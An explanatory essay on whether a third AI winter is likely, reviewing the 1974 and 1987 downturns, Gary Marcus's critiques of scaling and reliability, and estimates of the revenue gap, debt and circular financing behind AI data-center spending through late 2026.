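# Will there be a third AI winter? Forecasts and arguments

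## What an AI winter is, and what happened after 1974 and 1987

An AI winter is a period of years in which both funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall far below their earlier levels. Writers usually count two, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 1993 or, by some accounts, well past 2000. Since the boom of the 2020s began, people have argued over whether a third will follow.

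The threshold for "far below" is partly a matter of choice (some forecasting questions use a fall of 50%), but the definition excludes several events that people confuse with a winter. A stock-market crash is not enough, because share prices can halve in a few months while customers keep buying and laboratories keep their budgets. Internet use, for example, kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 therefore doesn't settle whether a winter has begun. A deliberate pause isn't a winter either. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The signers thought the technology was advancing too fast, and neither they nor its funders had lost faith in it.

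Technical progress can also stall while funding is plentiful. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, described such a time in a 1984 conference debate, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Ten years earlier, he had told a colleague that he could solve his research problems in ten years, and he admitted that he hadn't. Yet an official at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency (at times called ARPA), had just complained to him of having more research money than researchers to spend it on.

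### The 1984 panel

Historians usually trace the term "AI winter" to this debate, held at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott, also of Yale, opened by describing a worst case for the next five years, in which DARPA's large computing program would collapse, Japan's rival program would make no progress, every startup would fail, the big companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He thought this was unlikely to happen. He said some people already called this condition the AI winter, so he did not coin the phrase.

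In the published transcript, nobody sets out the four-step chain reaction that many later accounts credit the panel with predicting: researchers turn pessimistic, then the press does, then funders make deep cuts, and finally serious research ends. Marvin Minsky, the MIT pioneer of AI, was not on the panel, though some of these accounts say that he and Schank gave the warning. Mitch Waldrop of *Science* magazine mentioned Minsky once, as a fellow guest at a seminar that Isaac Asimov had organized that week.

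Schank himself feared a shorter chain of events that didn't involve the press, which he called "completely and utterly irrelevant". Exxon, Texas Instruments and other large companies were setting up AI groups, often with people who had learned the subject from a book. He expected that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would go over DARPA's head and complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

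John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the best-known commercial AI program of the day, doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He considered customers who were mistaken about what the programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, or how often a finished program would make mistakes. In each case he expected the customer to become better informed and remain a customer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was even more confident. When an audience member asked whether the agency might repeat its 1970s retreat from speech research, he put the chances at "nil".

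### 1974–1980

The first winter followed very ambitious promises. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organization in "much less than 25 years". Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

Researchers had a practical reason to talk this way. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), points out that early AI was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed very expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell. The field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that success was close. In the United States the sponsor was DARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and without formal competitive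 review. In Britain it was the Science Research Council, which John McCarthy of Stanford, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, described as the main funder of the country's university science.

In Britain, the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent survey of AI. Lighthill had no background in the field. He charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. However, in *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) showed from archival papers that the council had steered the survey beforehand. Haigh goes further and argues that the survey's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

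In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, though both had delivered less than people had hoped. He was much harsher about the work meant to join the two into a single science of intelligence. He called this work "Building Robots", and it included hand-eye coordination, language and common-sense problem solving. Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one general cause of failure, the combinatorial explosion. If a program must choose among ten moves at every step, there are 10¹⁰ possible plans of ten steps and 10¹¹ of eleven, so a computer ten times as fast can search just one step further ahead. Programs got around this only where their makers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. Lighthill also noted that the promises had continued, with respected scientists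 writing to him in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

British academics lost confidence in AI, the council among them, and an overview later attached to Lighthill and colleagues puts the length of that loss at almost a decade. The next large effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part of Alvey, a £350 million government computing program. (Lighthill's own view, in a letter that year, was that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie moved to the sidelines.)

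In the United States it is less clear that funding collapsed. The Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in 1969 amid anger over the Vietnam War and the military's hold on universities, limited the Defense Department to basic research with a direct military use. DARPA's managers now had to defend AI on those terms, and they asked for interim reports and tangible results. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the agency had committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971, to a program on understanding speech. One of the program's systems, HARPY, came close to the targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, and DARPA cancelled the planned second five years.

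The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled people at DARPA talking about teaching researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year to almost nothing. However, the National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, and Ohlander told the 1984 panel that most of the program had stayed intact.

Interest did not fall either. Haigh found that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computing, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the coldest years. Membership doesn't measure funding, but this growth makes it hard to say that the field as a whole went through a winter in the 1970s. Britain did have a funding winter, while American researchers lost some projects and worked under stricter terms.

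### 1987–1993

Nobody seriously disputes the second winter. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written down with human specialists. Haigh recounts this history in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott had designed for the computer maker DEC to turn customers' orders into working configurations. It started with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Investors funded startups, and large companies funded their own AI groups. Governments also began spending on AI after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that people could talk to. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which its managers promoted to Congress by promising military applications, including a self-driving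 vehicle.

The first problem with expert systems was maintenance. A small change in knowledge or working practice could make a system obsolete, a weakness McCarthy called brittleness, and someone then had to rewrite the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, an expense few other companies could afford. Companies had bought the software to depend less on scarce experts, but maintaining it required AI specialists, whose wages had risen because they were also scarce.

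Then the market for specialized AI hardware collapsed. Most American AI programs used the language Lisp, and several firms, two of them offshoots of MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors built to run it. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun ran Lisp well enough for far less money, and a market of about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. The cheaper machines would have displaced the specialized ones even if expert systems had been easy to maintain.

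DARPA withdrew at the same time, three years after Ohlander's "nil". Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, thought expert systems were merely clever programming and cut AI funding deeply. At the end of that year the agency abandoned its self-driving vehicle, and its leaders turned to high-performance computing for numerical work. Wider federal budget cuts added to the pressure on AI funding.

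Only a few people had to change their minds for this to happen. In Britain in 1973, one research council and one outside adviser were enough. In Washington in 1987, the head of a single office could do much of the damage. There were more private buyers, but for most of them AI was a small experiment that a manager could end without harming the main business.

This time interest fell as well. In Google's collection of English-language books, mentions of artificial intelligence in 2010 were below a third of their peak and still dropping. Some of that decline reflects a change of labels, since neural network researchers had been working under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. But there is other evidence of a decline. The Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, went to no AI work between 1995 and 2010, and Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalled continuing concern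 about a winter in 1993–95. Haigh concludes from such evidence that the slump lasted two decades, much longer than the usual dates imply.

The winter after 1987 was not universal. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Expert systems also stayed in use. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 in use and a North American market of about $250 million a year. A useful technology can remain in wide use during a winter while investors and research agencies avoid its name.

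### Self-driving cars, and the number of winters

DARPA's cancelled vehicle was followed by a much larger commercial effort to build self-driving cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but they did not appear. Ford and Volkswagen stopped paying for Argo AI, the self-driving company they jointly backed, and it closed in October 2022. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise.

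Self-driving cars went through what would count as a winter if unmet expectations and departing funders were enough, but the money came back quickly. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, when it was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several cities, and another $16 billion in February 2026. These are single deals, not an industry total, so they don't show how deep the dip was. Alphabet was rich enough to keep paying through the disappointing years, and outside investors returned once there was a service to look at.

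Self-driving cars are one branch of AI, and the number of past winters depends on whether a branch can have one. American support for machine translation largely ended after a committee of scientists, ALPAC, issued a damning report in 1966. Neural network researchers struggled to get funding through the 1970s, after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of the simplest networks. Writers who count such episodes find four or more winters, while Haigh, who considers the whole field, counts one. Anyone who uses past winters to predict another therefore has two cases at most, and the earlier one is doubtful outside Britain.

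### The argument from analogy

People who expect a third winter because of the first two are relying on three premises:

1. The technology falls short of what its promoters promised.
2. The funders withdraw.
3. The withdrawal lasts for years.

A winter by this route requires all three premises to hold, and each can fail even if the earlier ones are true. Its probability is that of the first premise, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both. Someone who put each of these at 60% would get about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). John McDermott objected to the second premise in 1984, arguing that disappointed customers may simply learn what the product is good for. In self-driving cars, the first premise came true, the second partly did, and the third failed.

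The multiplication can also give too low a figure, because it covers only one route to a winter. The Mansfield Amendment, the federal budget cuts of the 1980s and Sun's cheaper workstations all took money away from AI, regardless of whether it worked. Funders could leave again for reasons such as a recession or higher interest rates, even if AI had performed as promised.

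## Gary Marcus and the argument that the technology will disappoint

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for years that AI will fall short of what its promoters promise. He also knows the industry from inside, having worked at Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning startup that Uber bought. His case began as a technical criticism and has become a financial one. It now consists of four claims:

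- Scaling, which means improving models by training or running them with more computing power and data, brings smaller and smaller gains.
- Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, stay unreliable.
- Unreliable systems don't repay the companies that buy them.
- Developers all use nearly the same methods, so none of them keeps a technical lead, and price wars remove their profits.

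These claims can fail separately. A price war, for instance, could ruin the makers of an excellent product.

### Diminishing returns from scaling

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the technique of training neural networks with many layers, and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". Many of the weaknesses stemmed from one problem, which is that networks perform well only on cases that resemble their training data. He illustrated this with his own experiment from 1997, in which he trained small networks to return the same binary number they received, but showed them only even numbers. The networks handled some even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to output a 1 as the last digit. Adding more units or layers didn't help.

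By 2022 the industry's answer was scaling. Researchers at OpenAI had found that language models improved steadily as they received more data. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), a Nautilus essay, Marcus objected that this trend measured how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding them. He also thought the trend was only an observed regularity that could end at any time, and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". William Eden, who forecast an AI winter in a 2023 Twitter thread, reached a similar conclusion by considering the limits of hardware. He expected the world's computing power for AI to grow at most another 100-fold, which he thought was too little to produce a transformative system without a new architecture.

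The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has hit a wall. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the proof took up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At dinner the night before, someone had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's community verified it, and quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier, forecasters had expected it in 2035. Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model also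 proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes break down and give infinite speeds.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it would carry over to other fields. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Medicine and business have no comparable library, and computers can rarely check answers in those fields. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which changed little outside chess. In October, when OpenAI released an earlier batch of mathematical results, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, had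 complained that the company disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, so outsiders couldn't judge how general the system was.

The point about human guidance is weak. A tool that helps a mathematician settle the best-known problem in the subject has clearly kept improving, and Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The point about checking is much stronger. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything that one can definitely test. That would cover a lot of programming but not negotiating a contract, an example Marcus borrows from the journalist Jeremy Kahn. How much paid work a computer can check remains in dispute.

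According to *“AI空头”思考*, Long Yue's (龙玥) Chinese account of a podcast, Marcus said that pure scaling had run its course by about 2024. He said later progress came from code interpreters and other tools built around the models, which he traces to symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic. He may well be right about the cause, but funders who are paying for better systems have been getting them, and they have little reason to care which technique was responsible.

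### Unreliability

Marcus has the most evidence for this claim. In 2018 he cited a test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added irrelevant sentences to the passages given to sixteen question-answering programs. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. In 2022 he described giving GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model, a story about a very thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, published in August 2023, Marcus wrote that he had been complaining about such invented facts, usually called hallucinations, for 22 years.

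Eden argued that going from 99% reliability to 99.9% or 99.99% is far harder than reaching 99%, and that most of the economic value lies in work that needs more than 99%. Arithmetic supports him when tasks are long. A job with 100 steps, where an error in any step spoils the whole, succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

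Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI governance, replied to Eden in 2023 that people were looking at the wrong tasks. They pay attention to the most impressive things models can do at any given time, which models often fail at, and don't notice older abilities becoming dependable. In his example, GPT-3 failed to sort a list of ten single-digit numbers in all 50 attempts, even after seeing 32 worked examples, and about two years later ChatGPT succeeded in five out of five. Five attempts is a tiny sample, but the improvement is clear enough. Grunewald accepted that his reply works less well for driving, which combines many smaller tasks and can go wrong if any one of them does.

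Many jobs resemble driving in this respect. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport recalls that technology executives had promised a "digital labor revolution" from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. He describes one agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long made a similar argument about household robots, and Marcus cites him in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* when predicting that these robots will remain "all demo and very little product".

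However, Newport made an exception for programming, where agents did catch on. Marcus had expected programmers to remain happy customers because they are trained to find and fix a model's mistakes. Errors persisted, as he predicted, but they put off fewer buyers where the work was easy to check.

### Whether buyers get their money's worth

Marcus warned in 2018 that executives who were investing massively in AI might be disappointed. By 2023 he was predicting that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) probably wouldn't earn a trillion dollars a year if nobody could fix hallucinations. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, November 13, 2026), he pointed to a series of studies that found no return on investment, and to companies such as Klarna that made big claims for AI and then rehired people.

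Programming is a good place to test this because programmers use AI heavily and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted didn't rise. The typical AI-written request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other requests, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Colleagues accepted both kinds at the same rate.

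Reviewing was harder to speed up. The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of developers acting as reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Some of the gain from the doubling may therefore be lost later, when faults that nobody caught show up. The data also come from a single company, and pull requests don't measure sales.

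In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether AI coding tools lead to more released software as well as more code. They combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with data on which AI tools each one used, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers, before and after the adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But MIT Sloan reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

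Demirer and colleagues favor the explanation that people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to decide what to build, review it and release it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a textbook production formula with that elasticity, if AI and human effort start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only 26% (the cube root of 2 is 1.26).

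For a single employer, 30% more releases could easily be worth the price of the tools, though neither study measured profits. That increase is far smaller than the coding figures would lead one to expect, and if total usage doesn't grow, the new apps are mostly taking users from one another. Marcus's claim is too strong for programming, but the gap between code written and software used is the sort of disappointment he has in mind.

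### Price wars

In a list of predictions posted in March 2024, Marcus said that AI companies would have very little "moat", meaning an advantage that competitors can't copy, and that they would fight price wars. He now dates this argument to August 2023, but neither *Dud* nor *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, a follow-up eleven days later, contains it.

In the podcast that Long describes, Marcus said that the price of a token, the unit of text that developers charge for, had dropped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years, and that no company now stays ahead for more than two weeks. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, Marcus (2026) blamed the price wars on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

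But prices can fall without shrinking margins. A developer that keeps 90 cents of every dollar after paying to run its model can cut its price tenfold before it starts selling at a loss, so a thousandfold cut must come mostly from lower costs, unless the company is selling at an enormous loss. Customers also pay a premium for the newest models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already the leading developers in 2024, so something is keeping rivals out, even if it is only the money needed to compete.

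Marcus's better evidence is the companies' overall results. He cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, and says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever been demonstrably profitable, apart from one Anthropic quarter that he attributes to subsidies from Elon Musk. A company can earn a healthy margin on each sale and still lose money overall if it spends the proceeds on its next model. But that margin helps little if competition forces the company to keep developing new models indefinitely.

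### Marcus's record

Marcus publishes predictions and scores them himself. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged all seven items on his March 2024 list "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model OpenAI announced that December. An online critic gave him 3.25 out of 7, marking him down for expecting only modest corporate adoption and modest profits, for underestimating how many models would match GPT-4, and for predicting no massive advance in a year that brought reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Marcus called this reading uncharitable. For 2025 he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct, but several were very safe, such as one that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year.

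The predictions below are more directly relevant to an AI winter. Many were only that something "could" or "might" happen, so the verdicts are about whether it did.

| Date | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | If driverless cars disappoint, all of AI could suffer a sharp downturn | Wrong: the cars disappointed for years, and AI boomed |
| March 2022 | Scaling may be close to diminishing returns | Undecided for scaling alone, wrong for AI progress in general |
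| August 2023 | Nobody will solve hallucinations soon | Right |
| August 2023 | OpenAI may struggle to live up to its $29 billion valuation | Wrong: a 2024 funding round valued it at over $150 billion |
| March 2024 | Developers will fight price wars | Right |
| March 2024 | Developers will have very little moat | Undecided |
| March 2024 | No massive advance in 2024, with GPT-5 absent or disappointing | Right about GPT-5, wrong about the advance |
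| January 2025 | Valuations of major AI companies may start to fall in 2025 | Wrong: by May 2026 people were discussing $2 trillion for Anthropic |
| December 2025 | 2025 will prove to be the peak of the bubble | Right for the software company Oracle, wrong for Anthropic |
| December 2025 | No human-level AI in 2026 or 2027 | Undecided |

Marcus has predicted the technology's flaws well but misjudged how investors would respond to them. He wrote at the start of 2025 that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", and in November 2026 that high valuations had lasted a lot longer than he expected. Three days later, with AI shares falling, he wrote in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped. Even if he is right this time, his record is a poor guide to when funders will withdraw, and a winter depends on that as much as on the technology.

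### Human-level AI and funding

Marcus told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a machine with the flexibility of a human mind. Someone can agree with him and still expect funding to hold up, because a company that buys a coding tool needs it only to write code. In 2018 Marcus himself wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many", and in November 2024 he wrote in *CONFIRMED* that language models "will not disappear" even if they stop improving.

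Marcus's argument that the method's limits will lead to a collapse in funding also depends on a claim he made in the same post, that the valuations of companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft rest largely on the belief that scaling will produce AGI. Investors who are paying for AGI will leave when they stop believing in it. Grunewald doubted this in 2023. He reasoned that if investors had expected AGI within ten or twenty years, they would have been putting in far more than a few hundred million dollars at a time, so they were probably betting on ordinary products. Investors have since committed sums that are much harder to justify by ordinary products. By Grunewald's own test, this shifts the evidence toward Marcus's view, and it makes funding more sensitive to disappointment about AGI than it was in 2023.

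However, Marcus wants money to move from pure scaling to neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules, so it would still fund AI. He has never wanted AI research to stop, and he predicted in December 2025 that work on neurosymbolic systems would grow. If he is right that symbolic tools already account for much of the recent progress, the companies have begun this change while selling the same products under the same names.

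## The argument that AI spending cannot be repaid

Marcus expects funders to leave because the technology will disappoint them. Other critics accept that AI works but argue that companies have spent too much on it. They call this a bubble, a rise in asset prices or investment beyond what later earnings can justify. They say that AI would have to earn far more than it does now to repay the spending, that the industry covers the difference with debt and with money that suppliers give their own customers, and that the lenders can stop lending.

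Most AI spending is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and their chips. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the combined 2026 capital expenditure of five technology giants at up to $828 billion.

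### Cahn's calculation

The best-known estimate of the revenue needed to repay AI spending comes from David Cahn, a venture capital investor who has updated it for three years. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he supposed that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would soon sell $50 billion of them a year. He doubled this to $100 billion because each dollar spent on a chip requires roughly another dollar for energy. He then doubled it again, assuming that the business using the chips needs a 50% margin. One year's chips would therefore have to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime. Cahn made generous guesses about the AI revenue of eleven companies, and the total was still about $125 billion too low.

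Cahn raised the figure to $600 billion in June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, and to $840 billion a year later. In July 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised it to the current $1.5 trillion.

The doubling for costs other than chips holds up fairly well, though Cahn has changed what it covers. In 2023 it covered energy, in 2024 it also covered buildings and backup generators, and now it covers all data center capital expenditure other than chips. He says that Nvidia gave investors the same even split between chips and other costs in October 2023. As a check that doesn't involve Nvidia, he takes the roughly $750 billion that most forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026 and doubles it for the margin, which again gives $1.5 trillion. The match is partly luck, since Nvidia has other customers and hyperscalers use other chips. Cahn expects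 the Nvidia method to produce figures that are increasingly too low as memory prices rise and rival chips, such as Google's, take a larger share.

The doubling for profit is more of a judgment call. A company with a gross margin of *m* needs revenue equal to its costs divided by (1 − *m*), which is twice its costs at a 50% margin but only 1.43 times at 30%. In 2023 Cahn applied the 50% only to the final user of the chips, and noted that a margin for the cloud company would raise the total. He now spreads the same 50% across both. If each wanted 50%, the multiplier would be four. The price wars that Marcus describes would make even a 30% margin hard to earn. But investors can get their money back without a 50% margin, so revenue somewhat below Cahn's figure would mean poor returns but not necessarily losses.

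Nvidia has since reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Cahn's method then gives:

- $107.6 billion × 4 = $430 billion a year for chips
- $430 billion × 2 = $861 billion a year for data centers
- $861 billion × 2 = $1.72 trillion in revenue from customers

Cahn himself uses projected fourth-quarter revenue. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion in total revenue for that quarter. If data centers keep their 93% share, the result rises to $1.93 trillion.

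OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarized in December 2026. For Anthropic, Cahn cites a rumored $60 billion in July. The two figures, which total $110 billion, aren't quite comparable because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Axios reported in October that counting this way had produced a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI. The total also leaves out what Microsoft, Google, Meta and others earn from AI, some of it through better advertising that nobody reports as AI revenue.

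### How long the chips last

The $1.72 trillion is revenue over the whole life of the chips, while the $110 billion is revenue for a single year, so the roughly sixteenfold difference between them does not measure the annual gap. The revenue needed each year depends on how long the chips continue to generate revenue.

| Assumed life of the chips | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of $110 billion |
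|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $574 billion | 5.2 |
| 4 years | $430 billion | 3.9 |
| 5 years | $344 billion | 3.1 |
| 6 years | $287 billion | 2.6 |

A chip can lose most of its value years before it stops working. In 2024 Cahn warned that buyers were overestimating what their chips would be worth in three or four years, because Nvidia keeps releasing better ones. His example was a new chip with 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money. The new chip delivers twice the performance per dollar, so the owner of an older chip might have to halve its rental price to compete. Older chips lose value more slowly during a shortage, because customers then accept any chip that is available.

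The table covers only one year's purchases. If companies keep buying five-year chips at the same pace, they will eventually have five years' worth running at once. Each year's batch needs $344 billion in revenue a year, which adds up to $1.72 trillion again, and the total is the same for any lifespan. Longer-lived chips give the industry more time to find customers and let it buy fewer replacements, but they don't reduce the revenue needed to justify buying at today's pace indefinitely.

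Earlier purchases also have to pay off. Cahn estimates that everything bought since ChatGPT launched in late 2022 needs to generate roughly $3 trillion in revenue over its lifetime. Over five years that would be $600 billion a year, more than five times what OpenAI and Anthropic bring in.

A gap of this size could close if revenue grew fast enough. The newsletter A Letter a Day puts Anthropic's first-quarter 2026 revenue at about $4.8 billion, or $19 billion a year. If the rumor was right, the company had roughly tripled its annualized revenue by July. Cahn, who had worried in 2024 that OpenAI was earning most of the industry's revenue, wrote that people should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth. He credits AI coding with giving data centers a clearer way to make money. OpenAI's annualized revenue, by contrast, was roughly unchanged over the two months to the end of November.

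Ed Zitron, a publicist who writes a technology newsletter, doubts that the gap can close. *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* (July 2025) compares more than $560 billion of capital expenditure by five companies over two years with about $35 billion of AI revenue. Zitron argues that generative AI lacks the economics of ordinary software because every request uses expensive computing and heavy users can cost more than they pay. OpenAI's accounts still fit that description. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. But Zitron underestimated demand, since Anthropic's revenue alone may now be well over $35 billion a year.

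On most reasonable assumptions, AI revenue would currently need to be about three to five times higher to repay the spending. Whether that shortfall closes depends on growth over the next few years, and someone has to cover it in the meantime.

### Debt and circular financing

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for data centers out of their own profits. In its *Financial Stability Review* of November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow, the cash a company has left from its operations after capital expenditure, had turned negative that year at most US hyperscalers. The ECB also cited forecasts that the biggest US technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030 (both reported in Croucher 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). S&P Global Ratings expects six companies to spend over $7 trillion from 2025 through 2030.

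Borrowing covers much of the shortfall. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their debt to $350 billion by July, according to Dina (2026) in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*. Far larger sums don't appear as debt. Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* how a hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data center that another company will own, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the building is in use.

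Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana through a joint venture 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The ECB estimated that Anthropic and seven big technology companies had more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026. The US Federal Reserve, using a different method and a different set of seven companies, counted more than $3 trillion.

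Not all of these commitments add to the sums in Cahn's calculation, because many are promises to pay for data centers that his method will count once they are built. But they do change who suffers if revenue disappoints. A company that pays from its profits can stop building, while one that has signed a long lease must keep paying. In the ECB's downside scenario, the hidden debt gradually moves onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets and their credit ratings fall.

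In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to customers who use the money to buy its products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid anything. Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Profits can also be circular. Lichtenberg notes that Alphabet and Amazon have booked income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, which is also a large buyer of computing power.

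The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". This describes the problem better than fraud or fake sales, because the chips are real and the laboratories use them. Nvidia also has less at risk than the headline figures. Its gross margin is about 75%, so chips it sells for $10 billion cost it about $2.5 billion to make. If the laboratory that bought them failed, Nvidia would lose that amount and whatever another buyer would have paid. The larger risk is that everyone else plans for demand that depends on Nvidia's willingness to invest. The company now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such investments.

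### Whether the lenders will stop

Hyperscalers now pay more to borrow, but they can still find lenders. On November 6 Christine Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told two members of the European Parliament that large bond sales had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros. She said euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly, with only small, temporary effects on similar companies. She expected AI borrowing to grow substantially and spread to more firms.

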